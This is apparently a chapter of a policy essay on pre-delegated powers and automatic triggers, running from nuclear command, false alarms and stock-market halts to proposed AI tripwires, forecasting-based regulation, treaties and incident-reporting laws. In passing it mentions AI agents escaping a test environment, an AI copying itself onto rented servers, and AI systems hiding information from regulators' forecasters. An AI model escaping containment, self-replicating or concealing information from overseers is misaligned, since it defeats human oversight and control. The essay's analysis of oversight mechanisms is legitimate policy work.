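If a law had required companies since 2025 to tell an outside body whenever agents escaped a test environment, someone outside OpenAI might have learned of the May incident weeks before the break-in. Such a report would have helped only if its readers had recognised the danger that OpenAI's staff missed and been able to persuade the company to keep its tests switched off on 7 July.

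## Powers delegated in advance and rules that fire automatically

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had the authority to stop the hacking test, but no rule specified when they had to use it. Governments can settle such questions before an emergency through pre-delegation or automatic triggers. Pre-delegation gives a named person authority to act under stated conditions without asking again, as when a fire officer may break down a door without a warrant. An automatic trigger is a rule that takes effect without a new decision when a measurement reaches a set level, much as a sprinkler opens when the air gets hot enough.

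With both delegated powers and automatic rules, people deliberate beforehand, when they have time to consult experts and argue over the wording. Pre-delegation shortens the decision, but the delegate still has to interpret the warning signs. An automatic trigger removes that step too, because its drafters have already decided what a given reading means.

Delegated powers and automatic rules do not speed up detection or implementation. In the earlier example of an AI system copying itself onto rented servers, interpretation took 6 of the 50 days and the decision took 10. A delegate who decided instantly would cut the response to 40 days, and a trigger that eliminated both steps would cut it to 34, but either response would miss the 30-day window.

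### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the 1950s, American planners feared that a Soviet attack would kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a response. President Eisenhower therefore authorised the use of nuclear weapons in advance, in steps described in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In 1956 he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in 1959, detailed instructions for the heads of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the Atlantic and European commands.

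A White House summary from 1964, which the National Security Archive also published, shows how the authority varied with the situation.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to strike the United States | Attack them with nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting the president |
| Major attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, after making every effort to reach the president, but not against Soviet territory |
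| Nuclear attack on the United States, with the president out of reach | Order an attack on Soviet territory |

The commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would kill the fewest people. Eisenhower thought using nuclear weapons against military targets far from cities was much less serious than using them elsewhere.

The instructions also barred commanders from responding to minor incidents. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which reproduces the text from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Commanders also had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". A 1957 draft, summarised in Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (2020), required them to use no more weapons than necessary and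 to report to the president at once.

Eisenhower doubted that written conditions could cover every case. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*, he asked at a meeting in December 1958 whether a commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. Eisenhower also mentioned Japanese aircraft's sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* in China in 1937 as the kind of incident he did not want to turn into a major war. Officials assured him that each commander's instructions would deal with such contingencies.

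He also worried that commanders would pass the authority down. At a meeting in June 1958, he said that delegating it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions. He later insisted that nobody extend the authority to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval.

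Invented numbers can illustrate his concern. Suppose each person with the authority has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it in any year. The chance of at least one misuse in 30 years is about 0.2 per cent with seven such people and 19 per cent with 700. A local commander could respond sooner, but each extra delegate increases the risk that someone might start a war by mistake.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander what to do if he lost contact with Washington and did not know why. He was to try every available means of communication, which he should have identified beforehand. If they all failed, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. An unusually bad communications failure, whether accidental or caused by an enemy, could have met this condition without a nuclear war.

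Outsiders could not point out such problems. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower's officials discussing how to stop a congressional committee from asking about the advance authorisations. The first published reference to the authorisations appeared in the early 1980s.

Later presidents kept the arrangement. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that a subordinate who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander could mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in place, and President Johnson renewed them in 1964 with few changes. Research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, indicates that some form of pre-delegation continued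 at least until the late 1980s. The delegation had no end date, although each use of the power would have ended when communications returned.

### Launch on warning

Pre-delegation dealt with the loss of the president. Military planners also feared that Soviet warheads could destroy the missiles in their silos. "Launch on warning" means firing the missiles after sensors detect an attack and before the first warhead lands. The president must choose among prepared options in minutes, but he still makes the decision, so launch on warning is neither pre-delegation nor an automatic trigger.

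According to Andrew Brown of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Russian land-based missile reaches the United States in less than 30 minutes. Launching American land-based missiles takes two minutes, which leaves at most 28 for everything else. Launching submarine missiles takes 12, which leaves at most 18. By Brown's account, the president has at most 12 minutes left after crews identify and report the attack and commanders explain the options. An attack from submarines close to the coast would leave less time. On 3 October 1979, a warning system wrongly reported a missile launch off Oregon, and the White House aide William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

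Supporters argued that the option made an attack less likely, because a Soviet planner could not count on destroying American missiles on the ground. Critics pointed out that nobody can recall a missile once it is launched. An official study from about 1960 noted that bombers could take off on a warning and turn back if it proved false, and expressed doubt that the United States should ever fire missiles on the word of a warning system alone. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that McNamara told an Air Force general he would never launch on warning, even if he had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive. In 1979, Odom wanted to cancel the option because he thought the sensors were not good enough and that American missiles launched in reply would hit empty Soviet silos.

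George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the rapid-launch posture as candidates but kept it in office. Brown proposes instead that the president order the military to plan for retaliation over days, using forces that can survive an attack. That would lengthen the warning window, so the president would not have to rush the decision.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated an attack got into the live warning display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which then showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and that the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war took off without him. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

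The false alarms of 1980 came from a faulty computer chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, partly to check that the line worked. The chip sometimes changed the zeros in this message to twos. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents, which disagree on some details.

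| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a conference call |
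| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a "threat assessment" |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD correctly judged after three minutes that there was no attack, but the officers took another half an hour to end the alarm, by which time a real missile from Russia would have landed. They could see direct satellite and radar data showing no attack, but still gave weight to implausible numbers on a display. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little if procedures leave no room for saying that the machine's output makes no sense. When the fault recurred three days later, SAC's crews started their engines again.

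The engine order was a form of pre-delegation. SAC's duty controller could give it without waiting for a conference, and did so within two minutes. This was tolerable because the crews could switch the engines off again. Eisenhower had refused to let local commanders decide on nuclear strikes, but a much more junior officer could safely control a reversible step like this one. It still carried some risk, since Soviet officers might have seen the American preparations and begun their own.

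Accounts differ on which false alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In the best-known version, Odom rang him at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, following the memoir of Robert Gates, then on the White House staff. Boing Boing (2016) relays the writer Eric Schlosser's version, which gives 220 missiles and the date 3 June 1980. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball 2019, updated 2020) also gives the June date, but blames the simulation software, which caused the November alarm.

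Gates probably combined two incidents, and the June date fits his account much better than the November one. The June alarm ran from 2:25 to 2:58 in the morning, while the November alarm came mid-morning in Washington, when nobody would have had to wake Brzezinski. The reported figures of 220 and 2,200 contain only twos and zeros, as the faulty chip would produce, while the November screens showed 1,400. Headings in a later National Security Archive posting also quote Odom saying he monitored the conference call on the night of 3 June.

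### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew the system was new and unreliable.

Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and Kimball writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. But Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that the alarm apparently went up the chain automatically and reached the General Staff, as others had before. Even if the leadership had believed it, the first step was a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible but did not order one. Leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering retaliation.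 Petrov's judgement helped, but the procedure also gave others time to conclude that the alarm was false.

If the Soviet leaders waited, an American strike might kill them first. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which Brown says went into service in 1985. It used missiles that carried radio equipment instead of warheads. They would fly over the country and send launch orders directly to the surviving nuclear missiles. After a preliminary command, officers in a reserve bunker could start this process if nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership and the General Staff had been lost.

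In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in which Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", would retaliate by itself. They would have switched it on during a crisis, after telling the other side. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never ran in this mode. Perimeter therefore remained a case of pre-delegation with automatic communications, though how much freedom the officers in the bunker had is still unknown.

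Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who is confident that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Having enough missiles gave leaders the same confidence. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A guaranteed response can give leaders more time to think, although a fault in the system that guarantees it would be catastrophic.

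### Always and never

Brown calls the underlying conflict the "always/never dilemma". The military must always be able to use nuclear weapons when the president orders it, and must never use them by accident, without authority or because of a mistake. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. Removing warheads from missiles makes an accidental launch nearly impossible, but a surprise attack might then succeed.

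In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Navy thesis, Marsh (1985) treats this as the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in Wald's test. A commander can shift the balance by deciding how many sensors must agree. Suppose two independent sensors each miss 5 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet periods.

| Rule | Real attacks missed | False alarms in quiet periods |
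|---|---|---|
| Act if either sensor reports an attack | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Act on one sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Act only if both report an attack | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false alarms a hundredfold compared with using one, but nearly doubles missed attacks. Both figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. In June 1980 several command centres showed missiles at once, but they were all receiving messages from the same faulty equipment, so their agreement did not confirm an attack.

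Marsh concluded that accidental war was not very probable under a policy of "launch under attack", but significantly more likely under launch on warning. The Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically, while others reserve "launch under attack" for a policy that waits for confirmation. On that second reading, Marsh's result is what one would expect from the table, since confirmation reduces false alarms but takes time.

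### Emergency statutes

Legislatures can delegate powers in advance too. More than a hundred American statutes give the president powers that he can use only after declaring a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president signs a declaration, names the statutes he intends to use, publishes the text and sends it to Congress. The powers are then available immediately, without a vote.

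Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because earlier emergencies had never ended. The one Roosevelt declared in 1933 to close the banks was still in force more than 40 years after they reopened. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider ending it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution that needed no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional, and Congress then changed the law so that the president could veto the resolution. Ending an emergency against the president's will now takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

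The time limits have had little effect. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. In 2025 more than 40 emergencies were in force. Congress mostly ignored the reviews due every six months and did not vote on ending an emergency until 2019, when President Trump vetoed the resolution. Congress did end the COVID emergency in April 2023, but that was three years after the declaration, and President Biden signed the resolution.

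The annual limit on emergency powers fails because the president who holds them also decides whether to renew them. Some members of Congress have proposed that an emergency should end after 30 days unless both chambers approve it. Presidents could still act at once, but an emergency would no longer continue if Congress did nothing.

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. The declaration had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. He plans to bring it back in January, when his Democratic allies take control of both chambers.

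A president could declare an emergency quickly, but the declaration would unlock only powers that Congress had already written into law, mostly for other dangers. Most current emergencies rest on a 1977 law about economic sanctions, which requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. That law would be a poor fit for an AI system that escaped from a company in California. A 1934 law lets the president close wire communications, but only during a war or the threat of one. Officials might have to stretch such laws to cover an AI emergency, and companies could challenge that in court.

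### Stock-market halts

American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when share prices fall sharply, which happens several times in some decades and never in others. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent brings another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. If the fall reaches 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day.

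The rule goes back to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6 per cent in a day. A presidential commission recommended "circuit breakers", trading halts that would give traders time to find out what was happening, raise money they owed and decide whether prices made sense. The exchanges adopted the first version in 1988 and raised its thresholds in early 1997. It first halted trading that October. In 1998 the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, because the old ones, set in index points, had come to represent fairly small falls.

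The new thresholds proved too high in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9 per cent at its worst, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. The market-wide halt never fired because the fall did not reach 10 per cent. Regulators traced the start of the crash to a large automated order to sell futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 when investors were already nervous. Other computer programs rapidly bought and resold the same contracts, and buyers withdrew.

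A much smaller trigger did fire at 2:45:28 p.m., when the Chicago exchange that traded the futures automatically paused them for five seconds. That was too short for any committee to meet, but long enough for programs that traded in milliseconds to recalculate. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price soon began to rise. The timing suggests the pause helped, though the price might have recovered without it. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

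Regulators afterwards adopted pauses for individual shares and lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts to their present levels. The market-wide halts fired four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Each time, trading stopped after the market fell 7 per cent, and once it resumed the fall did not reach the next threshold of 13 per cent. The halts did not prevent heavy losses, and the S&P 500 closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. The halts were meant to stop panic or faulty programs from setting prices, but investors had good reasons to sell that month.

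A known threshold can also change how people behave before they reach it. A trader who sees the market down 6 per cent, and fears being unable to sell later, may sell at once and push the market towards the halt. Economists call this the "magnet effect". Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later paper by Hui Chen and colleagues, presents a model in which a halt also makes prices more volatile as they approach it.

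On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that automatically halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. Both limits were reached that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in overnight, and prices fell that far in about a minute. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

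The American evidence is weaker. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found signs that traders hurried their orders before the 1997 closure. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect, but its members had helped to run the system. March 2020 was also a poor test because three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, one almost immediately, so traders had hardly any time to rush their orders beforehand. The wider gap between the first two American thresholds, six percentage points instead of two, probably also reduces the magnet effect.

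Traders who hurry are merely protecting themselves, whereas an adversary could exploit a known threshold deliberately, as in the network monitoring example.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The snapback procedure for UN sanctions on Iran meant that states that wanted the sanctions to stay lifted had to win a vote. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and its allies worried that, if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions in the UN Security Council. Under the procedure the Council adopted, any state in the deal could formally report serious non-compliance by Iran. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

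Britain, France and Germany sent the notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and on 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. A proposal to impose the same sanctions in the ordinary way would almost certainly have been vetoed.

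Snapback combines the two devices. A state first uses its pre-delegated power to judge that Iran has broken the deal, and the 30-day rule then runs without further action. The rule ran on time, but the decision to trigger it took years. Iran exceeded a limit in July 2019, a year after the United States withdrew from the deal, and the European governments spent the next six years trying diplomacy. The procedure's approaching expiry in October 2025 finally forced them to act, with seven weeks left.

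Vague wording also led to disputes. In August 2020, the United States tried to start snapback, claiming that the 2015 resolution still listed it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal, and the Council took no action. In 2025, Russia, China and Iran again disputed whether the procedure had been lawful. An automatic rule that formally restores sanctions cannot make a government that rejects them inspect ships or freeze accounts.

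### What the successful cases have in common

The market halts and SAC's engine order worked better than emergency statutes, and not only because of their subject matter. The four conditions that matter most are a measurable trigger, a reversible action, a time limit and a later review.

| Case | Trigger | Can people reverse it? | Time limit | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber crews start engines | Missiles on a screen | Yes, at once | None fixed | Military and Senate inquiries |
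| Advance authority for nuclear weapons | An attack, with the president out of reach | No | Until contact returns | Report to the president, but Congress kept in the dark |
| US national emergency | The president's judgement | Usually | One year, renewable without limit | Congress rarely votes |
| Stock-market halt | A fall of 7, 13 or 20% | Yes | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Regulators and exchanges |
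| Snapback | A state's complaint | Only by a new resolution, which a permanent member can veto | None once sanctions return | None built in |

A measurable trigger prevents arguments during an emergency, but only if the measurement tracks the danger. The number on Strategic Air Command's screen was precise, but it did not correspond to any real missiles. Checking the measurement against a second source that fails in different ways offers some protection.

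Reversibility determines how much certainty a response needs. If acting on a real threat would prevent the whole harm, it is worthwhile on average when:

probability that the threat is real > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + harm prevented)

If a pause costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $99 million, it is worth making once the probability of that loss is just over 1 per cent. If the response would cost $99 million, the probability must exceed 50 per cent. A response that people can undo quickly does less harm if the alarm is false, so the investigators in the monitoring example could freeze an account sooner than they could order a full shutdown.

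A time limit further reduces the harm a measure can do and forces somebody to make a fresh decision. This works only if the measure lapses when nobody acts and the person who benefits from the power cannot extend it alone. A limit can also be too short. Fifteen minutes is enough for traders to check the news, but investigators who needed six days to understand an attack would have to renew a 15-minute freeze hundreds of times.

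Later review corrects thresholds that people guessed wrongly. The exchanges changed the market-wide thresholds three times between 1988 and 2013, and the last two changes followed public episodes that exposed the old thresholds' flaws. NORAD changed its message format after June 1980. The nuclear instructions of 1959 had no comparable outside scrutiny, and their basic terms were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

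## Conditional laws, treaties and red lines for AI

A conditional rule for AI sets the response in advance, as the rules for stock-market halts do, so when a warning arrives, people only have to establish whether the condition holds.

A conditional rule needs a trigger, someone to judge whether it has been met, a required response, someone who can suspend that response, and a penalty for ignoring it. Leaving out any of these brings back the delay the rule was meant to prevent. If a law named a dangerous capability but didn't say who would test for it, officials and companies would argue during the emergency about whose test counted.

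### If-then commitments and tripwires

Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay the model if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can support the same commitment, because those who think it is far off expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

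Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls capability X a "tripwire". A good tripwire marks a plausible threat that could arise fairly soon and do enormous damage, with a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion as a rough guide. It should also be specific enough to test and require safeguards that are hard to build, since developers can apply an easy fix straight away. Karnofsky proposes six candidates:

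- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state weapons programme produce far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion much cheaper
- greatly strengthening a state's cyber operations
- finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

### From a test result to a government order

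Karnofsky's main example is the first of these tripwires. The easiest test to run is a set of questions about biology and chemistry. A poor score is reassuring, but a good one is only weak evidence of danger, because answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through the work. A "limit eval" is the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. Here, that might mean having the model guide amateurs through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

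Suppose 12 of 20 amateurs succeed with the model's help, while only 3 of 20 succeed without it. The developer then has to assume that the model has the capability. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even determined users from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the developer cannot do both, it should neither release nor store the model.

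A purely voluntary commitment relies on the company to carry this out. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would add outside enforcement. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", the case could proceed as follows.

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier reaches its conclusion |
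| 3 | The verifier refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who issues a provisional order suspending the model |
| 13 | The company's time to request a fast hearing runs out |
| 43 | The Secretary must rule on the company's request |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 138 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

A provisional order would bind the company on receipt. Breaking it could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could face ten years in prison.

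The table assumes that the Secretary acts on the day of the referral, but the bill sets no deadline, so an unwilling Secretary could delay acting on the verifier's report indefinitely. The Secretary also has to judge whether the risk is imminent, which makes this a pre-delegated power, not an automatic trigger.

Companies have sometimes acted on their own commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic did not wait for a definitive test, which would have delayed the safeguards.

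### How early the trigger has to fire

Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when a model gets close to the tripwire. The size of the buffer depends on how long the safeguards take to prepare and how fast AI improves:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2<sup>(lead time ÷ doubling time)</sup>

Lead time here means the months needed to test a model and put the safeguards in place. Suppose testing takes two months, building the safeguards takes six, and AI becomes dangerous when it can carry out projects that would take a person 16 months.

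| Doubling time | Trigger as a share of the dangerous level | Project length at which the rule must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1/2 | 8 months |
| 4 months | 1/4 | 4 months |
| 2 months | 1/16 | 1 month |
| 1 month | 1/256 | 2 days |

If capability doubles every month, nearly every useful model would set off a trigger low enough to leave time for a response. Preparing the safeguards beforehand solves much of this problem, because only testing then remains. If testing takes two months, the trigger could be set at a quarter of the dangerous level.

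### Regulation triggered by forecasts

A capability test can also miss a danger if nobody thought to test for the relevant capability. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using forecasts of harm as the trigger instead. A government agency or its contractor would run AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the probability passed a set level, the company would have to pause development, and human auditors would examine its safety.

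Each forecast would be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. They then estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with the model as a substantial cause.

The forecast must assume that the company goes ahead. Otherwise, forecasters who expected the regulator to intervene would predict little harm, and the regulator would then not intervene because the forecast was low. Under the same method, a pause can end only after the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

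Whether AI can forecast catastrophes is unknown. In Abaluck's analysis of a public forecasting test, the best models of 2025–26 were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than proven human forecasters. Inside information might make the models more accurate, but Abaluck wants evidence of that before anyone relies on them. Disasters are too rare to provide that evidence. If the true risk were 5 per cent a year, there would still be a 60 per cent chance of ten years without a disaster, compared with 90 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent. Abaluck would therefore test the models on frequent events such as model release dates and test scores, though skill at predicting those may not carry over to disasters.

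False alarms are another difficulty. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. If ten forecasts each had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly crossing the threshold in a given week, at least one would do so in 18 per cent of weeks. Requiring a high reading to last several weeks would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

Companies or their AI systems might also hide information from the forecasters. Abaluck would use several forecasting models from different developers, keep the models' identities secret from the companies, and punish deliberate concealment with fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. Abaluck accepts that AI systems will probably still hide things sometimes. The right threshold for action is also unsettled. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require immediate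 action, but a much lower figure might justify a pause.

### A conditional treaty and red lines

A conditional treaty would let countries finish the slow process of ratification before an emergency. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in November 2024. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would judge when that point had come. In a 2025 paper, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten added audits for developers above a threshold of computing power.

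A government that thinks the danger is remote gives up little by signing a conditional treaty. But once the treaty's conditions are met, the country with the most advanced AI would have the most to lose by complying. It could dispute that the conditions had been met, or leave the treaty.

The treaty would also need a rule for when the institutes disagree. If the American and Chinese institutes both had to agree to a halt, either could veto it, but if one could act alone, it could halt the other country's work on weak evidence. A compromise would let one institute start a short halt that continued only if the other confirmed the danger.

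Red lines forbid a behaviour, capability or use outright. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Suggested examples included giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human approval. Governments had reached no such agreement with less than a month left before the deadline.

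A government can obey a red line on use by keeping AI away from its nuclear weapons. A red line on behaviour is harder to enforce, because people may not learn that a system can copy itself until it does. In that case they would need a test and a prepared response, as with any other conditional rule.

China is extending its emergency management system, which has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper, recommends that the first two phases include the kind of policies that Western AI companies have adopted, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards chosen in advance for each level of risk. A worrying test result would then go to officials who already have a chain of command and practice in handling emergencies, but their experience with floods and industrial accidents might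 not help them interpret it.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A government must learn of an incident before it can order a response. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that the purpose is to keep the authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law is much narrower than a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

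New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. PYMNTS reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats.

The last column of the table divides each deadline by the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over a simulated company network.

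| Rule | Status | Deadline | Multiple of 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 23 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days | 23 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days | 11 |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | 4.7 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours | 4.7 |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act, when lives are in imminent danger | In force / bill | 24 hours | 1.6 |
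| China's rules on serious cybersecurity incidents, for most network operators | In force | 4 hours | 0.3 |

All the American deadlines are too long for a fast network attack. The Chinese rule, which covers cybersecurity in general, shows that a government can require a report within hours, although the first report may include little more than the fact that something is wrong.

For slower threats, the reporting deadline can determine whether a government-ordered shutdown happens in time. In the earlier example of an AI system copying itself onto rented servers, better monitoring would let the company understand the problem on day 11, and a rehearsed shutdown would take five days. If the company used all 15 days to report, a shutdown ordered immediately would still finish on day 31, one day after the window closed. With a 72-hour deadline, officials would have 11 days to decide. A company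 that can stop the system itself should do so at once, so the report matters most when the company cannot or will not.

Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so an escape that harmed nobody might never trigger the reporting deadline. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

### Two bills on emergency shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to restrict or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. Congressman Ted Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

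But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The sponsors were able to introduce the bill within two days of OpenAI's admission because they already had a draft. The early drafting also helps explain why the bill's exclusion of structured testing fits the break-in so badly.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
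| Who can issue an order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Condition | An incident "has occurred" | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models covered | Those offered as a service | Released models and those still in development or internal use |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Company's first appeal | Within 48 hours, with an answer in five days | Within 10 days, with an answer in 30 |
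| Highest daily fine for defying an order | $20 million | $10 million per violation |

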